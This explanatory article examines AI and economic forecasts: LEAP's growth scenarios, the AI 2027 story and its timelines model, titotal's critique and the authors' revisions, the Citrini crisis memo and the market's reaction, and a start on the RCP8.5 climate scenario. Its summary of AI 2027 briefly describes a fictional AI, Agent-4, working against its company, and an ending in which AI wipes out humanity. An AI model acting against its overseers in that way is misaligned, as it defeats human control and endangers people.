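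Combining the group's figures gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%, not 2.2%. C's high probability raises the average chance of "rapid", but C's high growth forecasts do not change the medians. Using averages in every column would still give a mismatch, with a weighted figure of 3.1% and an average overall forecast of 4.0%, because the economist who thinks "rapid" is most likely also expects the most growth from it. The weighted sum matches the overall forecast exactly only when it uses a single forecaster's averages.

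Even for one person, weighting median forecasts by their probabilities can give a different figure from the overall median. Someone who gives a 14% chance to growth of 10% and otherwise expects 2% has a median forecast of 2%, because the higher figure is unlikely, but an average forecast of 3.1%. A website that weights published medians by published probabilities can therefore produce a growth rate that no respondent forecast.

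### How far the ranges overlap

The typical range for growth in 2025–2029 is 1.2–5.5% under "rapid" and 1.0–4.0% with no assumption about AI progress. Assuming very fast progress raises the top of the range by 1.5 percentage points but the bottom by only 0.2, so the "rapid" range still covers most of the other one.

Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each economist's low, central and high estimates, then merged the curves to combine disagreement among economists with each economist's own uncertainty. In the merged forecasts, growth has an even chance of exceeding 3.38% under the "rapid" scenario and slightly more than a 25% chance when no scenario is assumed.

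The rapid scenario accounts for only about 7 percentage points of that 25%, because it has a probability of about 14% and growth exceeds 3.38% in half of those cases. The other 18 points or so must come from the slow and moderate scenarios. Under these forecasts, if the US economy did grow faster than 3.38% a year, AI progress would be more than twice as likely to have been slow or moderate as rapid.

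The ranges for labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, also overlap. In the merged forecasts for 2030, participation has an 80% chance of lying between 56.9% and 65.2% with no scenario assumed, and between 53.1% and 64.4% under "rapid". For 2050, the range under "rapid" is 44.8% to 64.7%. The low end would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce, while the high end is above the 2025 rate of 62.6%.

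Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how capable AI will become, not about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from these forecasts. In the forecasts of growth to 2030, economists' disagreements about growth within a given band account for 16.1% of the total variance, and their disagreements about AI progress account for 0.3%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty.

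Bands can be far more informative than this. In the researchers' example, two invented forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% if progress is rapid, and between 2.0% and 2.4% otherwise. The difference between bands accounts for 89% of the variance for this pair, compared with 5.1% for the real economists. Bands are therefore more informative about growth when forecasters think AI progress affects the economy more strongly.

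The study's AI industry and policy specialists expected a stronger effect than the economists did. Under "rapid", their median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 was 5.3% a year, against the economists' 3.5%, and their typical low and high estimates were 2.3% and 9.3%. Some people in the industry expect even faster growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and top band may not capture such views. They also suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data because the survey displayed it prominently.

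## AI 2027: a dated story, the model behind it and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes one possible world and gives dates for its events, whereas the LEAP researchers put percentages on three. The project is a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Almost a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks.

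The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI can do the work of the company's best programmers, faster and more cheaply. By September, a successor called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and has begun to work against the company. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the company keeps using Agent-4 and AI eventually wipes out humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control.

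The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the arrival of advanced AI, and on comments from more than 100 people. Of its two endings, the race ending follows what seemed most plausible to the authors at each step, while for the slowdown ending they decided in advance that humans would still be in control and looked for the most likely way to get there. The slowdown ending therefore describes how things could go well, and is not a forecast in the same sense as the race ending.

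### Calculated dates and written events

Five supplements to the story cover computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI improves once it can do AI research), the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. The timelines and takeoff supplements contain the calculations behind the main dates. A simulation gave a wide spread of dates for an AI that can replace the best programmers, and the authors chose a date within it, March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, then shortened the time to allow for AI's help. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The authors called this pace roughly their median guess but thought it could be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months from March to December would take nearly four years.

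Other passages look just as precise but have no such calculation behind them. When OpenBrain releases a cheaper model in July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the company, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. These figures read like poll results, but they are an unmodelled outcome that the authors made up to show a hostile public.

The story of China stealing an OpenBrain model in February 2027 is only partly based on calculation. AI 2027 works out how thieves could copy a file of about three terabytes by taking some 4% of it from each of 25 servers. Each piece would be around 100 gigabytes and could leave the building in a couple of minutes. The calculations show that such a theft is feasible, but not that China would attempt it that month or succeed.

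*AI 2027* does warn readers that its story becomes less certain as it goes on, and calls the part up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 because, according to the project's *About Us* page, that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Agent-4, the whistleblower and both endings come after that. The warnings are in boxes and on a separate page, while the story continues in the same confident present tense.

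### What the authors said about 2027

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that can do almost everything people can, but it was not their median, the date by which they gave such AI an even chance of arriving. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story in a livelier style, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the project, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. Alexander described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that things would move at least that fast.

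The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In one of the project's first simulations, the most common year for superhuman programming was 2026, the median was August 2027, and the 80% range stretched to 2039. The most likely year can also have far less than a 50% chance.

On the website, however, the authors introduced the story as their "best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy. A reader could easily conclude that they expected superintelligence in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note near the top "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In January 2026 they published *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* to correct press coverage. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, journalists had misreported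 the newer forecasts, and the authors stressed that they had never been confident of 2027.

Kokotajlo also testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. We can't tell from the invitation whether senators took 2027 for a median, a most likely year or a certainty.

### How the timelines model works

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as AI that could use 5% of the company's computing budget to supply 30 times as many programmers as the company has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

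One of their two methods extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can do. It starts in March 2025, when AI succeeded at 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and assumes that the length doubles every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought the trend had to reach tasks of about a month and a half of working time, while Lifland thought it had to reach ten years. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more.

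The other method, which Lifland preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. It then adds time for the skills the test leaves out. Some of those times came from data and others from intuition. To estimate how long AI would need to learn to work without outside feedback, Lifland combined several rough guesses, asked a chatbot for the resulting range, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it "seems roughly right".

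The simulation draws most of its inputs from ranges, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. Its April 2025 medians were 2027 or 2028, depending on the forecaster and the method. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030 once they had allowed for politics, the economy and other outside factors. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch arrived at 2033.

### A curve that reaches infinity

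In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model and its code. Much of it concerned the rule that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last, which the OECD later used for "progress accelerates". Under this rule, as in the OECD's version, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, they all fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in December 2028, whatever task length it starts from. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each forecaster's requirement without the model's other adjustments.

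| Starting length | Length required | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 billionths of a second | 1.5 months of work | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row is based on a test that a Reddit user ran and titotal reported. With the full simulation set to start from 15 billionths of a second, the median moved to 2035, but the most common arrival date was still in mid-2026. Lifland answered in a note to the supplement that anyone who assumes a much lower starting point should also assume a lower chance of acceleration. That is a reasonable answer to a test with an absurd input, but it doesn't address the second row, where the inputs are the forecasters' own. The forecasters disagreed by a factor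 of 80 about what AI must be able to do, and the accelerating curve reduces that disagreement to a difference of less than eight months in the forecast.

The result depends far more on the 10% figure, for which Lifland and Jurkovic gave little justification. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 20% after less than 23. Yet this was one of the few inputs that the first version of the simulation did not vary.

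Titotal also drew six curves through METR's data, each with a story to justify it, and endorsed none of them. Five reach Jurkovic's requirement between mid-2026 and 2031, and the sixth levels off before reaching it. The past data can't show which curve is right.

### A bug, an unused calculation and a misleading graph

The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research before it can replace programmers. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the part of the multiplier above 1 grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The forecasters meant to increase that part by a constant percentage at each step, which would make research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code instead increased the whole multiplier by a constant percentage, which gives 3.06. Titotal noticed the problem by running the formula backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier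 of about 0.6, which would mean AI had slowed research down, while Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had sped it up by 3–30%. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note on the bug, which had made the median about nine months too early.

The RE-Bench calculation had a different fault. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past scores, which reaches a top human score in 2026, but Titotal found that the simulation never used it. Instead, the simulation used date ranges the forecasters had entered, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The supplement lists those ranges, but readers could still think the dates came from the curve.

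The story's website had a graph in a box explaining why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. It showed task lengths curving upwards through METR's data. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it online, adding new AI models as they came out, to show that progress was keeping up with the prediction. But the curve had not come from the simulation, so new results that fell on it did not test the model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. Lifland told titotal that the graph was meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted real runs of the simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

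In December 2025 the authors replaced the graph with one from an actual run of the model and explained the mistake beside it. Readers had good reason to trust the original graph because it appeared next to a link to a real model. Publishing the code made the error discoverable, but finding it took unusual effort. *The practical value of flawed models* had also rerun the simulation and set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missed how strange the curve was.

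### The authors' reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and accepted several of the corrections. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the combined effect of these and other fixes on the task-length method. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The bug accounted for nine of those months. Most of the rest came from changes Lifland had made in May after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest of these changes allowed for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out.

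They kept the accelerating curve and thought it deserved more than the 45% they had given it. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, no limit on the length it can handle. If AI reaches that point after a finite amount of progress, steady doubling can't fully describe its growth, because a finite number of doublings never reaches infinity.

Titotal replied that the curve takes AI from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, with no obvious cause, since neither computing power nor data would change much in that time. The authors' argument is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but not to expect it at a particular time or to choose 10% over any other figure. Lifland partly conceded this a year later, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting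 from task lengths: nobody knows what length would be enough, and people disagree so strongly about acceleration that their predictions can differ vastly.

The two sides also disagreed about what a weak model is good for. Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on it and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors liked such plans too, but pointed out that many choices depend on a date whether or not anyone states it. Someone who starts law school is betting that lawyers will still have work in ten years. The authors thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building and publishing the model, but a weaker one of displaying its results beside a story, where few visitors will learn how much of the model was intuition.

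### The interactive model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the simulation with a new model, hosted on a website and introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model has three stages. AI first takes over programming, then learns the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. Full automation of programming arrives three to five years later than in the old model, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. Lifland's median, for example, moved from 2030 in April 2025 to early 2032 at the start of 2026, though the two dates are for slightly different milestones.

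Many of the inputs are still judgements, but according to hapticpaper's *AI Futures Model* (2026), a short summary of the release, users can now edit them and watch the dates shift. A user who doubts the accelerating curve no longer has to read the code to see what happens without it.

The website shows uncertainty as a probability distribution of arrival dates. The forecasters publish separate distributions based on their own settings, so readers can see how unsure one forecaster is and how far two of them disagree. The distributions have long tails towards later dates. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the distributions, the AI Futures Project said that it should on average, but that slow progress might widen them by spreading the probability over more distant years.

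This display covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model's structure. In August 2026 the team added other ways of estimating when AI will take over programming. Their preferred method uses "uplift", or how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 50% faster, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain to 1 makes them twice as fast. The method projects further doublings until the gain is large enough. A company's revenue from AI can be used instead of uplift. Neither method depends on task lengths, so comparing them gives some idea of the error due to the choice of method.

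### Forecasts up to November 2026

The forecasts moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The August update changed the dates only slightly. By then, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. At that harder milestone, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

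In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are conditional on no large, deliberate slowdown in AI development, but in the same post they call for one. If companies followed that advice and the superhuman AI researcher did not arrive in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

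The main reason for the change was METR's estimate, five days earlier, that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR's 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests widened the range to 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. The same calculation gives about 1.1 at the bottom of METR's wider range and 2.5 at the top.

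A figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story. The Chinese article's summary misreported this as the forecast having moved forward by five months, although the body explained it correctly and kept METR's "We guess".

In August, the project's own model assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. To make a new forecast, the team kept only the simulated runs that matched the observed speed-up, which at that probability would leave fewer than 400 of every 10,000. They compared the result with those from several simpler methods.

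| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of the model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

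Filtering is a sound way to update a model that is basically right. But if the model missed the acceleration because of something it leaves out, the surviving runs match for the wrong reasons, and the dates they predict for later events are weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss and could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. The simpler methods avoid some of this problem and still mostly give dates in 2027, which makes the forecast more credible than the filtered runs alone would. But these methods aren't independent, since METR's estimate and the automation figures both come from inside Anthropic.

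The update brings the forecasts back close to the story's dates, which supports the part of *AI 2027* that the authors calculated. But faster research at Anthropic is not evidence for the story's stolen model, whistleblower or committee.

### One concrete story or several

The authors chose a detailed story because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". They argue that describing a whole future makes writers notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right. Kokotajlo had published one such story before, in 2021, about the years up to 2026. In it he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, among other things. The authors say he also got many things wrong, and one good result doesn't show how often the method works.

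*AI 2027* was specific enough for people to check it early and argue over its grade, which a vaguer story would not have allowed. LEAP's three bands can't be scored until a vote in December 2030, but *AI 2027* could be scored after ten months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the February figure was already 75%, and the median was 84%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected things like test scores and data centres. Uplift matters most because the story's 2027 events depend on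 it. AI companies' revenue was closer to the forecast, at 80% of the predicted level, and has since passed that level.

It is harder to test whether detail helps writers think. The authors say it forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are in such discussions. For example, they described when China would choose to steal a model, a question that would never come up with a label like "rapid". But the benefit is their own impression, and they had no comparison with a team that worked from bands.

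A detailed story also has drawbacks. Every added event makes the whole story less probable, and readers may remember the date better than the doubts about it. The authors could revise their forecasts but not the year in the title, and they spent part of the next two years explaining what they had meant by 2027.

None of their arguments requires a single story. They compare their work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, but armed forces play such games repeatedly because the outcomes vary. The project's own tabletop exercises also end differently, some with a world war and some with obedient AI. The authors offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and in their reply to titotal, who had written one, they called having several concrete scenarios "even more valuable" than having one. Several dated stories, each with its own checkable numbers, would keep the advantages they claim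 for *AI 2027* and make readers less likely to mistake any single year for the prediction.

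## The Citrini memo of February 2026: a fictional crisis and a fall in share prices

*AI 2027* had a model behind its main dates. Ten months later, on Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research (2026) published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a dated story that had no such model. Alap Shah co-wrote it and had supplied the idea. The story takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, looking back on an economic crisis that began because AI worked so well. The day after it was published, commentators blamed it for a fall in American share prices.

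The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo opens with US unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, 38% below its October 2026 peak.

### From coding agents to mortgages

The crisis starts with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. In 2026, companies use them to build software they previously bought, so software suppliers lose income and lay off staff. Consumers' agents then compare prices for everything. Margins shrink at delivery apps, travel sites, estate agents and card companies, which had profited from people's habits or impatience.

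In the memo, employers elsewhere also cut office staff and spend part of the savings on AI. In one example, a company's spending on employees falls from $100 million to $70 million while its spending on AI rises from $5 million to $20 million. Laid-off professionals end up in worse jobs, like the product manager who earned $180,000 a year and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. High earners account for a large part of consumer spending, so when they cut back, sales fall across the economy. Companies respond by buying more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs, in what Citrini Research calls a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

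By the second quarter of 2027 the US is in recession, and the losses reach lenders. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Life insurers hold many of these loans, and their regulators tighten the rules. Markets crash in November. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco are 11% lower than a year earlier, and investors are asking whether well-paid professionals can still repay their mortgages. Tax revenue has fallen along with wages, and politicians are still arguing about what to do.

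### Where 10.2% and 38% come from

Citrini Research shows no calculation for either figure. It wrote both as part of the scenario, in a format that makes them easy to mistake for data. The memo also contains invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, and it mixes invented events with real ones. For example, the software company Zendesk did take on about $5 billion of debt in a 2022 buyout, but its 2027 default is fictional.

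The memo warns that the fall in share prices could eventually rival the 57% drop of the 2008 financial crisis, so that number comes from history.

The memo's estimate of lost spending is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. The memo says that white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending, and that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. If the 2% who lost their jobs had been typical spenders and stopped all discretionary spending, the loss would be 0.02 × 75%, or 1.5%. For the loss to reach 3–4%, they must have been unusually big spenders, or people still in work must have cut back too. The memo suggests both, but doesn't estimate either effect.

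The memo also omits the number that matters most for a spiral, which is how many further layoffs each layoff causes. If 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause 50 more, which cause 25 more, and so on, the layoffs fade out and the total approaches 200. If every 100 layoffs cause 80 more, the total approaches 500. Layoffs continue without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before, and the memo gives no evidence that it would be.

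The working paper *Modeling ghost GDP* calculates losses from a chain of events like the memo's, in which job losses spread to household debt, company loans, shares and insurance. "Ghost GDP" is the memo's term for output that never circulates through the economy. The amount at risk is $15–18 trillion in the paper's mildest scenario and $62–72 trillion in its most severe, so the result depends heavily on the job losses assumed at the start. Anthropic's extreme scenario has 11.9% unemployment, close to the memo's figure, but the model behind that scenario omits the effect of lost wages on demand, so it can't support the memo's explanation.

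### What happened on Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% that Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.1%, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). The S&P had fallen further, by 1.6%, on 12 February, ten days before the memo came out. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that investors were already selling companies that AI might hurt.

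They also had tariffs to worry about. On the Saturday, President Trump had said he would raise a temporary tariff on imports from 10% to 15%, after the Supreme Court rejected his earlier tariffs. The European Parliament responded by pausing its approval of a trade deal with the US, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

The timing of the fall does little to separate the memo's effect from that of worries about tariffs. Sosnick (2026), writing at midday for the broker Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P had opened almost flat and briefly risen before it fell. Investors who had read the memo on Sunday could have sold at the opening, but so could investors worried about tariffs.

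The pattern of losses is better evidence. The share-price falls and the other explanations in the table come from *Stock Market Update*, a report by the financial news service Briefing.com.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | What happens to it in the memo | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Not mentioned | News that Anthropic's Claude can modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language |
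| KKR (asset manager) | 8.9% | Its shares fall after software loans default | A rival, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals |
| Capital One (cards) | 8.8% | Its shares fall more than 10% as AI agents avoid card fees | None given |
| American Express (cards) | 7.2% | It suffers most from lost office jobs and avoided card fees | None given |

The card companies' losses are the strongest evidence of the memo's influence. The report linked them to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, which is a specific step in the memo's chain of events rather than a general worry about AI. Tariffs explain the pattern less well, since TheStreet Pro reported that investors treated retailers and Apple as safe havens, although both sell many imported goods. The memo therefore probably affected which shares fell, but nobody can say how much of the index's 1.0% fall it caused.

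TheStreet Pro called the Citrini memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip may have been the first "partly caused" by self-published fiction. This more cautious account fits the evidence better.

Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors need not have read it as a forecast. In a simple calculation, raising the chance of a 38% crash by 2.6 percentage points lowers the expected value of shares by about 1% (0.026 × 38%). An investor who still thought the story very unlikely, but slightly more likely than before, had a reason to sell.

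Some headlines turned the memo into a forecast. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) said in its headline that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028, and International Business Times UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* used the word "prediction", which the memo's preface had rejected. But the market news service Newsquawk told its readers that the crisis was not what Citrini Research mainly expected.

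### Which links the economists attacked

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners despite announcements that it was a drama. He accepted that AI might disrupt many businesses and that people who lost income would spend less. He objected to the next step, the claim that their losses would reduce total spending. If AI makes production cheaper, he argued, prices fall and everyone else has more to spend.

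In the memo's own example, a company saves $30 million in wages. AI suppliers receive $15 million of it, and the other $15 million becomes higher profits or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who gain this money spend less of it than the laid-off workers would have.

Krugman saw one way for that to happen. If the losers had heavy debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he said there was no evidence for this. The memo's second half depends on such debts, namely mortgages and company loans. It describes how they could make a slump worse but does not estimate by how much.

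In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Frank Flight (2026) of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, disputed almost every step in the memo's argument. Flight first questioned the speed of adoption. Surveys showed no surge in daily use of AI at work, and job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. Flight also doubted that AI could replace so many workers so cheaply, because mass automation would need far more computing power, and the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Flight thought governments would probably step in as well.

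Fortune (2026) wrote that Citadel "systematically debunks" the memo, which is too strong. Figures from February 2026 can't refute a story whose recession starts in 2027, but they do count against its opening, in which the first wave of AI layoffs begins in early 2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives later evidence against the opening, reporting that in July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

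Flight's argument about demand rests on the accounting rule that a country's output always equals the total spent on it by consumers, businesses, government and foreign buyers (minus imports). Output therefore can't keep rising while total spending collapses. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", and to the memo's claim that in 2028 the output "is still there" but no longer passes through households. But the argument doesn't rule out a recession in which output and spending fall together, which the memo also describes.

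Neither critic addressed why companies would keep automating if it hurt their own sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), published a week after the memo, models the link between automation and sales. An employer that replaces a worker who costs $100 with an AI system that does the same work for $30 saves $70. With the paper's example values, the worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share that loss equally, the employer bears only $3.50 of it.

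Each firm therefore gains by automating even when it can see the damage to the industry. With these values and very many competing firms, companies automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. This supports the memo's claim that rational choices by each company can harm them all. But the basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to output and that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, which excludes most of what Krugman relied on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that some excess automation remains when these assumptions are relaxed. Firms in the model choose only once, so it has no spiral and produces neither the 10.2% nor the 38% figure.

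### The case for writing it anyway

Citrini Research defended the scenario in the memo itself. The preface says the scenario had been "relatively underexplored" and that readers might come away better prepared for unlikely but severe losses. The last lines return to February 2026, when shares were near record highs, and say the authors are certain that some of the events won't happen.

The claim that this risk was neglected is reasonable, because seven months later Anthropic's economists still left the loss of demand out of their model. A bank can also learn from asking what would happen if its safest borrowers lost half their income, whatever the probability. But the defence is a weaker justification for the precise figures, because the bank doesn't need an unemployment rate to one decimal place for this exercise. It would learn more from a second version in which the layoffs fade out.

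### Three conditions out of five

On 25 February, according to Octagon AI, the prediction market Kalshi opened trading on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen. Each contract pays $1 if it does, so a price of 31 cents implies a chance of about 31%. Under the rules given in Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the scenario counts as having happened if figures published before July 2028 show that at least three of five conditions have been met.

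| Condition | In the memo |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | 10.2% |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the contract was issued | 38% below its October 2026 peak |
| House prices down more than 10% in a year in any of six named cities | Down 11% in San Francisco |
| Labour's share of gross domestic income below 50% in any quarter | 46% of GDP |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | No figure |

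The memo's scenario would pass this test, though perhaps not because of its stock market crash. In the memo, the index falls 38% from about 8,000 to 4,960. That is slightly above 4,900, which is 30% below the index's actual level of roughly 7,000 in late February.

Unlike the memo's dozens of events, the contract gives people something they can check. But none of its conditions mentions AI. A severe financial crisis unrelated to AI could meet three of them by pushing unemployment above 10%, share prices down by more than 30% and house prices in Phoenix down by more than 10%.

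Traders first put the chance at around one in ten. By March it was above 30%, with more than $14 million traded, according to a Kalshi article. Solflare showed 27% in mid-May and 31% in mid-June. An Octagon AI analysis describes a steady price of about 23% "throughout the market's history", which doesn't fit these figures.

Kalshi presented 30% as the chance of the "Citrini scenario", much as the LEAP researchers had presented a share of votes as the chance of rapid progress. The price is better read as an upper limit on that chance, because the memo's full story would satisfy the contract. The story is probably much less likely than 30%, since many other futures would also satisfy the contract. We also can't tell from the price which step in the story traders find convincing, or whether they are thinking about AI at all.

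Events up to November 2026 gave little evidence for or against the memo's scenario. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's prediction market gives Bitcoin only a 20% chance of hitting $100k* (2026) put the S&P 500 at about 7,822 around 12 October, close to the memo's October peak. The index then fell in a sell-off related to AI. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reported that traders' odds of it passing 8,000 that year dropped from 72% on 13 October to 6% by 20 November. Between those dates, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) put the chance of a recession that year at almost zero. The low odds don't count against the memo, because its recession begins in 2027. The October peak is only weak evidence for the memo, since share prices can turn for many reasons.

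## RCP8.5: how a high-emissions climate scenario came to be called "business as usual"

Most AI scenarios for 2030 are too new for anyone to know how their labels will change over years of use, but climate research has an older example. In 2011, energy modellers published RCP8.5, a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Many researchers and officials came to treat it as "business as usual", the future to expect without further action on climate change, although the modellers had not said how likely it was. In April 2026, the scientists who choose scenarios for the world's main climate models dropped it from the next round as implausible.

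### Twelve billion people and ten times the coal

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", a path for the greenhouse gases and other pollutants in the atmosphere up to 2100. Climate modellers use it in their models to calculate the warming. The 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, which is how much these substances have changed the planet's energy balance since pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre.

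*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the storyline and energy model that produced the emissions. In the storyline, world population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, countries trade little energy or technology, and no government adopts a climate policy. The model calculates the cheapest way to supply this world's energy, which is mostly fossil fuel because the modellers assumed that renewables would improve only slowly. Coal use rises almost tenfold, and producers turn some of the coal into liquid fuel as conventional oil becomes scarce.

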